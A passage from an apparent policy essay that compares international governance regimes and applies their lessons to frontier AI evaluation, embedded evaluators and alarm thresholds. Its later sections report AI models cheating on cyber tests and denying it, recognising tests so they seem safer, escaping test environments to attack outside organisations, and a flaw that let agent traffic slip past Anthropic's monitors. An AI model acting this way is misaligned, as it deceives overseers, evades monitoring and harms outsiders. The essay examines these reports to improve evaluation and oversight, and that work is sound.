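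De Búrca and colleagues also distinguish experimentalist governance from the cases Elinor Ostrom studied, in which people manage shared resources such as fisheries. In Ostrom's cases, much of the users' knowledge remains tacit, they respond to one another tit for tat, and there is hardly any centre. Experimentalist governance has a centre that pools information, and local units must explain their choices to it and to one another, using agreed measures. This duty to explain is the feature most likely to fall outside Börzel's three categories.

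The older regimes support Sabel and Zeitlin on some points and Börzel on others. The American tuna embargo got observers onto foreign boats, but the United States could not have told the crews how to release dolphins, because nobody had yet compared the crews' methods. Similarly, FATF can threaten Monaco but cannot run its courts. Both threats fit Sabel and Zeitlin's description better than Börzel's. The water directive also shows that a hierarchy can be ineffective, since the rivers improved very little even though the directive was binding and enforceable in court.

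Börzel counts majority voting as partly hierarchical, because the majority imposes its will on the minority. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote can tighten the schedule for every party, including those that voted against. By this definition, the Protocol, the most successful of the five regimes, is more hierarchical than its admirers usually mention. Participation in intercalibration, the most successful part of the water regime, is also legally required, and the process ends in binding decisions.

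According to Rangoni and Zeitlin, penalty defaults support many experimentalist regimes but not all. If the model can work without one, the employment strategy was a fair test of it, and the results were poor. If it can't, Börzel is right that peer review needs coercion behind it, even if the coercion is called a penalty default. The five regimes favour the second answer, but coercion leaves much about them unexplained, such as how electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards without CFCs, or how biologists made river assessments comparable across countries.

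### Who gets a say

The other comments in the symposium were friendlier. Verdun (2012), in *Experimentalist governance in the European Union*, sees the approach as most helpful where EU institutions lack clear powers and governments will not accept a single policy. It may then achieve goals that ordinary EU legislation probably could not. Doing better than legislation could is a lower standard than success, and the employment strategy looks better by it because the realistic alternative in 1997 was no common employment policy.

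In *Reflections on experimentalist governance*, Fossum (2012) calls experimentalist governance a useful heuristic for understanding how complex political systems make policy, but argues that nobody can judge what it contributes to democracy without paying more attention to representation. Verdun also ends by asking what challenges this form of governance poses to democratic processes.

This criticism applies well beyond the EU. Forest communities in Ghana generally felt excluded from the timber talks, and few outsiders could have followed the calculations used to set the boundaries of good water. An official can satisfy every peer and still have no mandate from the farmers or taxpayers who would bear the cost, which may be one reason governments agreed on the measurements more readily than on the cleanup. De Búrca and colleagues accept that an experimentalist regime may not include everyone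 with a stake, but they defend the approach because it keeps decisions open to new participants.

### When rules become uniform

Experimentalists have also had to explain regimes that leave little room for local choice. *EU Regulation Between Uniformity, Differentiation, and Experimentalism* (Zeitlin and Rangoni, 2022) compares electricity and banking, where one country's choices quickly affect others. Grid operators must constantly balance supply and demand, and a fault in one network can spread to the next. Trouble at a bank can also spread across borders. According to the original theory, countries that depend on each other this closely should have too little room for local experiments.

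Zeitlin and Rangoni found that the rules in both fields had become more uniform and detailed. But national officials had helped write them by comparing local experience, and continued to revise them. Each version of a rule applied to everyone it covered until the rule was revised.

The rules for power lines between countries show how this worked. These lines can't carry all the electricity that traders want to send, so operators have to ration capacity. A 1996 directive required only that access be non-discriminatory. Most operators either gave each trader a proportional share or served whoever came first, but operators at the French-Spanish border held auctions. The Florence Forum, the twice-yearly meeting of regulators, companies and the Commission, compared the methods and preferred auctions. A 2003 regulation then required them everywhere.

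That regulation still allowed both explicit auctions, in which traders buy space on the line separately from the electricity, and implicit auctions, in which they buy both together. France, Belgium and the Netherlands tried implicit auctions, which the Forum judged more effective. Their system, called price coupling, calculated prices and flows for the linked markets together. A rival system on the German-Danish border, which calculated only the flows, gave disappointing results. In 2015 the EU made implicit auctions with price coupling the common rule.

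Leaving the choice open in 2003 was probably essential. If the regulation had required explicit auctions everywhere, the three countries could not have tested the alternative. A uniform rule removes some of the variety that peers need for a comparison, so a regime has to allow further experiments to keep learning.

Banking has more central control. Since 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the largest eurozone banks through joint teams of its own and national officials. Comparisons with other banks help settle disagreements between the ECB and a national supervisor, for instance over how much extra capital a bank needs. Front-line supervisors regularly propose changes to the manuals they use. National authorities held 21 of the 27 votes on the board that had to approve major decisions.

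The ECB can also take over the supervision of a smaller bank from a national authority. It had never done so when Zeitlin and Rangoni wrote, and they treat this restraint as a sign that the system works as a network. Börzel could cite the same fact as evidence of a shadow of hierarchy, in which the threat of a takeover makes using the power unnecessary. The banking case is therefore consistent with both theories.

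### Whether the experiments end

Burkhard Eberlein, a political scientist who studied European electricity up to the late 2000s, thought experimentalist methods mattered most at the start. Once the participants understood the technical problems, they could see who would gain or lose from each solution. With less left to discover, they had more reason to fight over the outcome, and ordinary legislation and enforcement became more important.

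Rangoni and Zeitlin set out this path and three others. A regime may return to ordinary rules, then resume experiments when those rules cause unexpected trouble. It may treat each solution as the start of a narrower round of experiments. Or the participants may keep the arrangement permanently because they expect new problems to keep arising. They conclude that the electricity case supports this last path, in which experimentalism reinforces itself.

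Their case is reasonable but not decisive. Wind and solar power have made electricity flows across borders harder to predict, and a joint group of regulators, grid operators and Commission officials monitors the network rules and may propose amendments. But the EU's rulebook has grown from about ten pages to hundreds, which one would also expect if officials had become surer of the answers. Eberlein did not expect experimentalist methods to disappear, and the two sides differ mainly over how much of the system still depends on them.

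Rangoni (2019), in *Architecture and policy-making*, argues that officials can use the same procedures in a more experimentalist or a more hierarchical way, depending on how uncertain they are and whether power is actually spread among them. An organisation chart therefore can't settle why some regimes worked and others failed, because a committee that once compared rival methods may later just approve the Commission's preferred one without any change to its rules.

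The electricity and banking cases suggest that a regime moves towards uniform rules when local differences harm other members and one method has done better in a comparison. It moves back towards experiments when conditions change and the rule no longer fits. Two incompatible ways of selling space can't operate on the same power line, but an Irish fish index does no harm in Finland, which would help explain why the water experts went no further than adjusting boundaries.

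*How the European Union reconciles uniform regulation with legitimate diversity* (2026) extends the finding to medicines and competition policy, and describes a "tighter" experimentalist architecture in all four fields. But the tighter version makes the concept harder to test. De Búrca and her co-authors reserve the term "experimentalist" for regimes that give local actors considerable discretion. If regimes with uniform rules also qualify as long as national officials help revise those rules, many ordinary regulators may qualify too, and it becomes harder to answer Börzel's question about what makes experimentalism distinctive.

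Zeitlin and Rangoni also measure success mainly by whether governments agreed, accepted the rules and carried them out. They don't show that electricity became cheaper or banks safer because of the process. Much of their evidence comes from interviews with regulators, officials and companies, many of whom had helped make the rules and had reason to describe the work as cooperative.

### What five cases can support

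Five regimes are too few to show which features cause success. Even if each of the first six rows of the table could take only two values, there would be

2⁶ = 64

possible combinations, and the five regimes can cover at most five of them. The causes also come in bundles. The ozone regime had a clear goal, an easily measured pollutant, a trade ban and a generous fund, and its largest producer could expect to sell the replacements. Taking away any one of these might have ruined it or made no difference.

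The cases were also not chosen at random. De Búrca and colleagues illustrated their theory with the Montreal Protocol, which was already known as one of the most successful environmental agreements. Sabel, who has written about ozone, and Zeitlin, who has written about employment and timber, both helped develop the theory. Most of the evidence on water comes from ecologists and official bodies, and it is less favorable. Regimes that collapsed early may have left too little behind to study.

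The results are also hard to rank, because tonnes of gas, healthy rivers, jobs, export licences and expert ratings have no common scale. A regime with an easily measured goal can look more successful than one that took on a harder problem. Anyone grading the regimes' features now already knows how each case turned out, and may grade more generously where the outcome was good.

Comparisons inside a regime avoid only some of these problems. Solvents and methyl bromide came under the same treaty, for example, but solvents were also easier to replace. A better test would compare countries that faced similar pressure with and without an experimentalist regime. The closest comparison in these five cases is not encouraging for the theory, because illegal logging fell about as much in Brazil without an agreement as in the countries that later signed one.

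## What this record predicts for frontier AI evaluation

The five older regimes did best where experts had to change a method, and worst where a powerful party had to give something up. Five cases are too few to estimate the odds for frontier AI evaluation, but they suggest that success may depend on which of these two things common standards would require. That, in turn, depends on who the local units are.

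### Institutes, states or developers

Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI choose how to test a model. Developers choose how to make it safe, and under the EU's code they also choose many of the tests and thresholds. States choose what a finding leads to, such as a fine, a delayed release or nothing.

Experimentalist governance should work best among institutes and worst among states, because they have different things to lose. An institute that adopts a better method can no longer easily compare its new results with its older ones. A state that lets foreign experts question its evaluations may reveal how well its agencies can use a model to break into computers. A developer that lowers its threshold may have to postpone a launch, but developers should come in between because the EU, at least, can penalise them.

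However, institutes depend on developers for early access to models and on governments for permission to share what they find. So they could align their methods as well as the water experts did and still see little change in what companies release.

### How AI fares on the four conditions

The first condition, that governments can't write complete rules, clearly holds. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that METR found. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read when they start, made Anthropic's software misclassify the agents' traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's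 infrastructure, so no legislator could have written a rule against it in advance.

Uncertainty can also discourage cooperation. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players had to invest together to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know where the catastrophe began, their investment collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Uncertainty about where the danger begins may therefore be a reason to leave the effort to others, even though uncertainty about which test works best is a reason to experiment together.

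The second condition, thin agreement on basics, is met among specialists. A Chinese researcher and a researcher from Cambridge led the World Internet Conference report that called for comparable evaluations. But the report left out military uses of AI, which governments can't easily do. A model that finds flaws in software is useful for both defence and attack, and an institute that explains how it got the best hacking performance from a model also teaches rivals how to do it. The United States and China may both want to prevent a disaster while each suspects that the other will use shared tests to catch up or get ahead.

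AI does better on the third condition, the participation of civil society. Private evaluators have found weaknesses that developers had missed, and they publish more than most governments do. But they depend on developers for access, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about their independence and the state of their science.

The fourth condition is not met for states and institutes. Governments have no shared penalty for a country that refuses to explain its tests, and it is hard to see who could impose one on the United States or China. The EU can fine developers or remove their models from its market, but it can't make an American institute answer questions from a Japanese one.

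De Búrca and colleagues' warning about very damaging and irreversible mistakes applies to AI. Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Mengesha argues that nuclear safety and pandemic regimes learned to coordinate through decades of practice, but that AI's growing potential for harm and shorter response times make such learning "undesirable or infeasible".

### Learning from tests before disasters

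This objection is much stronger against learning from releases than against learning from tests. When three institutes got different scores on the same mathematics benchmark in 2024, they found their mistakes without anyone being harmed. If an institute has early access to a model and learns from its peers that it gave the model too few tokens, it can correct the result before release. Governments can therefore compare ways of measuring danger without exposing the public to different levels of it.

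Institutes that compare results can keep improving their tests, whereas a fixed global test would soon be out of date. Comparing results could also reduce uncertainty about where danger begins. If the climate experiments are a guide to how governments behave, reducing that uncertainty might alone make governments more willing to cooperate.

Uniform minimum rules make more sense where a single failure can hurt everyone. Suppose ten countries each have a 5 percent chance of clearing a model that goes on to cause harm worldwide. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that the countries' mistakes are independent.) The chance that at least one country clears such a model is

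1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A country with excellent tests would still face most of this risk, because it can't protect itself from a careless neighbour. By contrast, a lenient river standard in one country seldom does comparable damage in the other nine.

The minimum should cover precautions whose value people already understand, such as isolating cyber tests from the internet, protecting model weights from theft and promptly telling anyone harmed by a test. American nuclear plants must escort every visitor in protected areas, and regulators would learn little from letting each plant try its own approach. The tests themselves should vary more, because if all ten countries used one flawed test, they could all clear the same dangerous model.

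### A worked comparison of alarm thresholds

Intercalibration could show whether institutes raise the alarm at the same level of danger. In this invented example, three institutes test the same models for cyber capability, each using its own methods. They convert their results to a common scale from 0 (no useful ability) to 1 (the ability of the best human attackers). Each institute tells its government that a model is dangerous if the model scores above the institute's alarm threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter.

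The mean of the three thresholds is

(0.50 + 0.56 + 0.71) ÷ 3 = 0.59

With a permitted deviation of 0.05, thresholds should lie between 0.54 and 0.64:

| Institute | Alarm threshold | Difference from the mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.09 | Too strict |
| B | 0.56 | −0.03 | Acceptable |
| C | 0.71 | +0.12 | Too lax |

Under the water experts' rules, C would have to lower its alarm threshold to 0.64, while A could raise its own to 0.54 but would not have to. A model at 0.67, which C used to clear, would then set off all three alarms. A model at 0.60 would still set off the alarms at A and B but not at C.

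When the standard is based on the mean, one lax member can pull it towards itself, which matters more for dangerous models than for rivers. Institute A counts as too strict only because C belongs to the group. Without C, the mean would be 0.53, the band would run from 0.48 to 0.58, and both remaining institutes would pass. If the institutes instead agreed that no threshold could exceed the group's median, C would have to lower its threshold to 0.56 and A could keep its own.

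### Too few models in the right range

The water method needs at least 20 to 25 common cases. There seem to be enough AI models, since the security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for 54 on its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. But few of them are at the frontier at any one time, and several belong to the same family and so are likely to share strengths and weaknesses.

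A small sample makes even the first step difficult. The water experts required each method's results to correlate with the others' at a significance level of 0.001. A correlation of about 0.68 would be enough with 20 models, but with five it would have to be about 0.99, so a good test could fail.

The range of the models matters too. Suppose the models that all three institutes have tested score between 0.20 and 0.60. Institute C's threshold of 0.71 is above every one of them, so the group has to extend its fitted line into territory where it has no data. The uncertainty of the line at a point x is

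standard error = s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)² ÷ S)

Here s is the typical scatter of the models around the line, n is the number of models, x̄ is their average score, and S is the sum of their squared distances from that average. With a scatter of 0.05 and five models at 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, the standard error at C's threshold is

0.05 × √(1/5 + 0.31² ÷ 0.10) ≈ 0.054

For simplicity, C's own scale has the same units as the common one. Allowing for the small sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for C's threshold runs from 0.54 to 0.88. This includes the whole permitted band, so the group couldn't show that C was too lax. With 20 models spread evenly over the same range, the interval would run from 0.65 to 0.77, and C would be just outside the band.

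Even that answer assumes the line stays straight above 0.60, which it may not. If C uses a small token budget, for example, its scores may level off for strong models while the other institutes' scores keep rising.

Institutes could get more cases by testing one model with several token budgets, or by testing checkpoints, which are copies that developers save during training. Either would fill gaps in the scale, but the extra cases would share the quirks of one model, so twenty checkpoints would provide much less evidence than twenty models. The institutes would also have to repeat the comparison whenever a new model scored above the range already tested.

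### Models that recognise or game the test

Unlike a river being sampled by a biologist, some AI models can tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluation organisation, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in a test and act differently once people are using it.

Models also cheat. When AISI gave five frontier models cyber tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. The highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та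 Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

Cheating and evaluation awareness can distort results in opposite directions. A model that finds the answers to a cyber test looks more capable than it is, while a model that behaves well because it has noticed the test looks safer than it is. A low cheating rate is therefore reassuring only with separate evidence that the model would have behaved the same way unobserved.

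Intercalibration does not help if a model recognises the kind of test that all the institutes use, because their results may agree almost perfectly and all be wrong. The water experts could check their indices against pollution. AI institutes need a similar outside check, such as records of how a model behaves in ordinary work.

Protecting tests from this problem can also make peer review harder. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't memorise the answers from training data, but this also stops outside experts from finding badly written questions. Institutes could share their private items with one another under a confidentiality agreement, which would require more trust than the Network has needed so far. Apollo Research also wants "white-box" access, which lets evaluators examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

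### Releases that outrun the review

Gray Swan's five newest model reports, three on Google models and two on OpenAI models, all date from 10 to 18 November 2026. With new models arriving this often, a four-month review of one model would probably end after its developer had released another.

Annual revision, the fastest cycle in the older regimes, would be far too slow for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want a finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For instance, if auditors cleared a model with 50 million tokens and no internet access, the clearance would lapse when the developer connected the model to the internet.

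They also propose auditing different subjects on different schedules. Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture at fixed intervals, review major releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use software to monitor faster changes continuously. Institutes could apply the same idea to their thresholds. In the invented example, they could agree to reopen the comparison whenever a new elicitation method raised any model's score by more than 0.05, since such a change could by itself move a threshold out of the permitted band.

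Testing every release in full would waste scarce staff time. If a developer can show that a new model is a cheaper version of one the institutes have already tested, a few spot checks may be enough. But the institutes would have to choose those checks themselves, or developers would have a reason to describe every new model as a minor update.

### Tests that harm outsiders

Biological sampling does little damage to a river, but tests of AI agents have already harmed people and organisations outside the laboratory. Besides the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents that the AI Office is investigating, Charnock and colleagues cite an August 2026 report that one of Meta's models reached the internet during a cyber test and compromised another company's systems. Anthropic's models escaped their test environments because the environments were misconfigured, and the incidents initially went undetected.

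Government tests carry the same danger. In *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Muncaster (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by AISI.

This is a problem especially for experimentalist governance, because it relies on many local units trying different things at once. Ten institutes that test the same dangerous agent separately learn more than one institute would, but they also create ten chances for it to escape. Isolating the agent reduces the danger but makes the tests less informative, because an agent without internet access can't show everything it would do in ordinary use and may more easily recognise that the setting is artificial.

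For the most dangerous tests, several institutes could share one well-isolated facility. They would agree on the test, watch it together and each score the logs by their own method. The repetition would not be fully independent, so a fault in the facility would affect every institute's results. But they could still find many mistakes by comparing how they read the logs, and only one team would have to contain the agent.

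### Evaluators inside the companies

An institute that tests a finished model over the internet can't see what the model did during training or how its developer uses it. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to what employees have. Charnock and colleagues call such work embedded assessment and compare it to inspections in banks, nuclear plants and food factories. The evaluators normally work in the company's offices, where they can question staff, read documents and examine the systems that control its AI agents.

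Early trials show why this could help. METR could find the monitoring flaw at Anthropic because it had access to the live system. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could ask how OpenAI had put together its data and request missing transcripts. But they couldn't query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

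Within days of the promises, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They listed five conditions:

1. Evaluators must be independent of the company, keep editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Companies should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where their conclusions differ.
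3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to limited and temporary redactions.
4. Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings.
5. Evaluators should have the same relevant access as senior staff who do similar work, including private conversations with employees.

Some signatories lead organisations that would be paid or funded to do this work, so they have an interest in its growth. They also know better than most people what evaluators need to see. Charnock and colleagues go further on timing and follow-up, recommending continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a senior employee who must answer for the company's response. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board and eventually to a government body.

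OpenAI's first programme is more limited. On 16 November it announced assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months and look for signs that models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

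In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that this falls well short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

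The rules on publication are better than those on access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which is voluntary, but concludes that it doesn't meet the chief executive's promise.

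Both judgements seem right. The programme gives outsiders evidence they could not have got by testing a released model, and Apollo's right to explain its limits lets readers see what that evidence does not cover. But OpenAI chose the assessors, and they could examine only what it agreed to, which gives it much the same control as the hosts of the employment strategy's meetings had.

An assessor inside one company also doesn't replace peer review, because nobody has to compare that company's methods with another's. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could compare their methods if they let it. Governments could ask for a common format for the public parts of these reports. Without one, even careful assessments might be as hard to compare as countries' early measurements of their rivers.

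### Likely failures and their remedies

| Likely failure | How it would happen | Early sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes agree on a wrong answer | A model recognises the kind of test they all use | The model behaves worse in ordinary use than in any test | Independent detection outside the tests |
| Findings go out of date | New models exceed the range that institutes have compared | Results appear after the developer has released a successor | Revision triggered by events |
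| Institutes test different versions of a model | Each negotiates its own access | Reports list different safeguards, versions or token limits | Pooled access |
| Reviews change nothing | No decision depends on them | No institute revises an official evaluation after a peer's criticism | Market-access conditions |
| Institutes hide what they missed | An admission could cost a national company a foreign market | Admissions stop once penalties begin | Penalties for refusing review, but none for admitting a mistake |
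| A leading power withdraws | Its government treats the tests as military secrets | It stays out of joint tests or classifies its methods | Shared tools that the other members can maintain |

Two of these signs are already visible. No public example exists of an institute revising an official evaluation because of a joint test. The United States has stayed out of two of the Network's three joint tests and classified its cyber benchmark. These signs don't prove that the Network will fail, but they make reviews that change nothing and the withdrawal of a leading power the failures to watch most closely.

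Independent detection exposed the secret CFC-11 production, and AI has a partial equivalent in open contests to break models' safeguards. In Gray Swan's November contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 1,179 of those people succeeded at least once. No developer or institute could have tried so many approaches alone. But these contests can't reveal what a company's agents do inside its own network. To learn that, outsiders need embedded evaluators, incident reports and warnings from other organisations whose systems an agent has attacked.

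Pooled access would let a developer make one agreement with a group of institutes, which would all test the same version under the same security rules. This would save the developer time and make the results easier to compare, but a spy or careless employee at one institute could expose material shared by all of them. The group could begin with models that are already public, where a leak would do less damage, and add unreleased ones as its members proved they could protect them.

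Governments with large markets could make reviews matter by allowing the sale of a frontier model only if its developer had submitted it for pooled testing and answered the evaluators' questions. This would also correct an unfairness that Charnock and colleagues see in voluntary assessments, which expose cooperative companies to legal and reputational risks while shielding those that stay out. The condition should be participation, not a good score. A company would then have less to lose from a frank answer, and an institute would have less reason to hide its mistakes. Each government could still decide under its own law whether the model was too dangerous to sell.

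A market-access condition would have little hold over a company that publishes its weights and earns little abroad, because people could download the model anyway. It might also provoke retaliation if the EU applied it to American companies without American support. Mengesha suggests milder incentives that a government could introduce alone. Companies and public agencies would file plans in advance stating what they would do if a model crossed a given threshold. Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation, access to public computing or the right to bid for government contracts. The company might also post a bond, which it would forfeit if it crossed its own threshold and failed to act.
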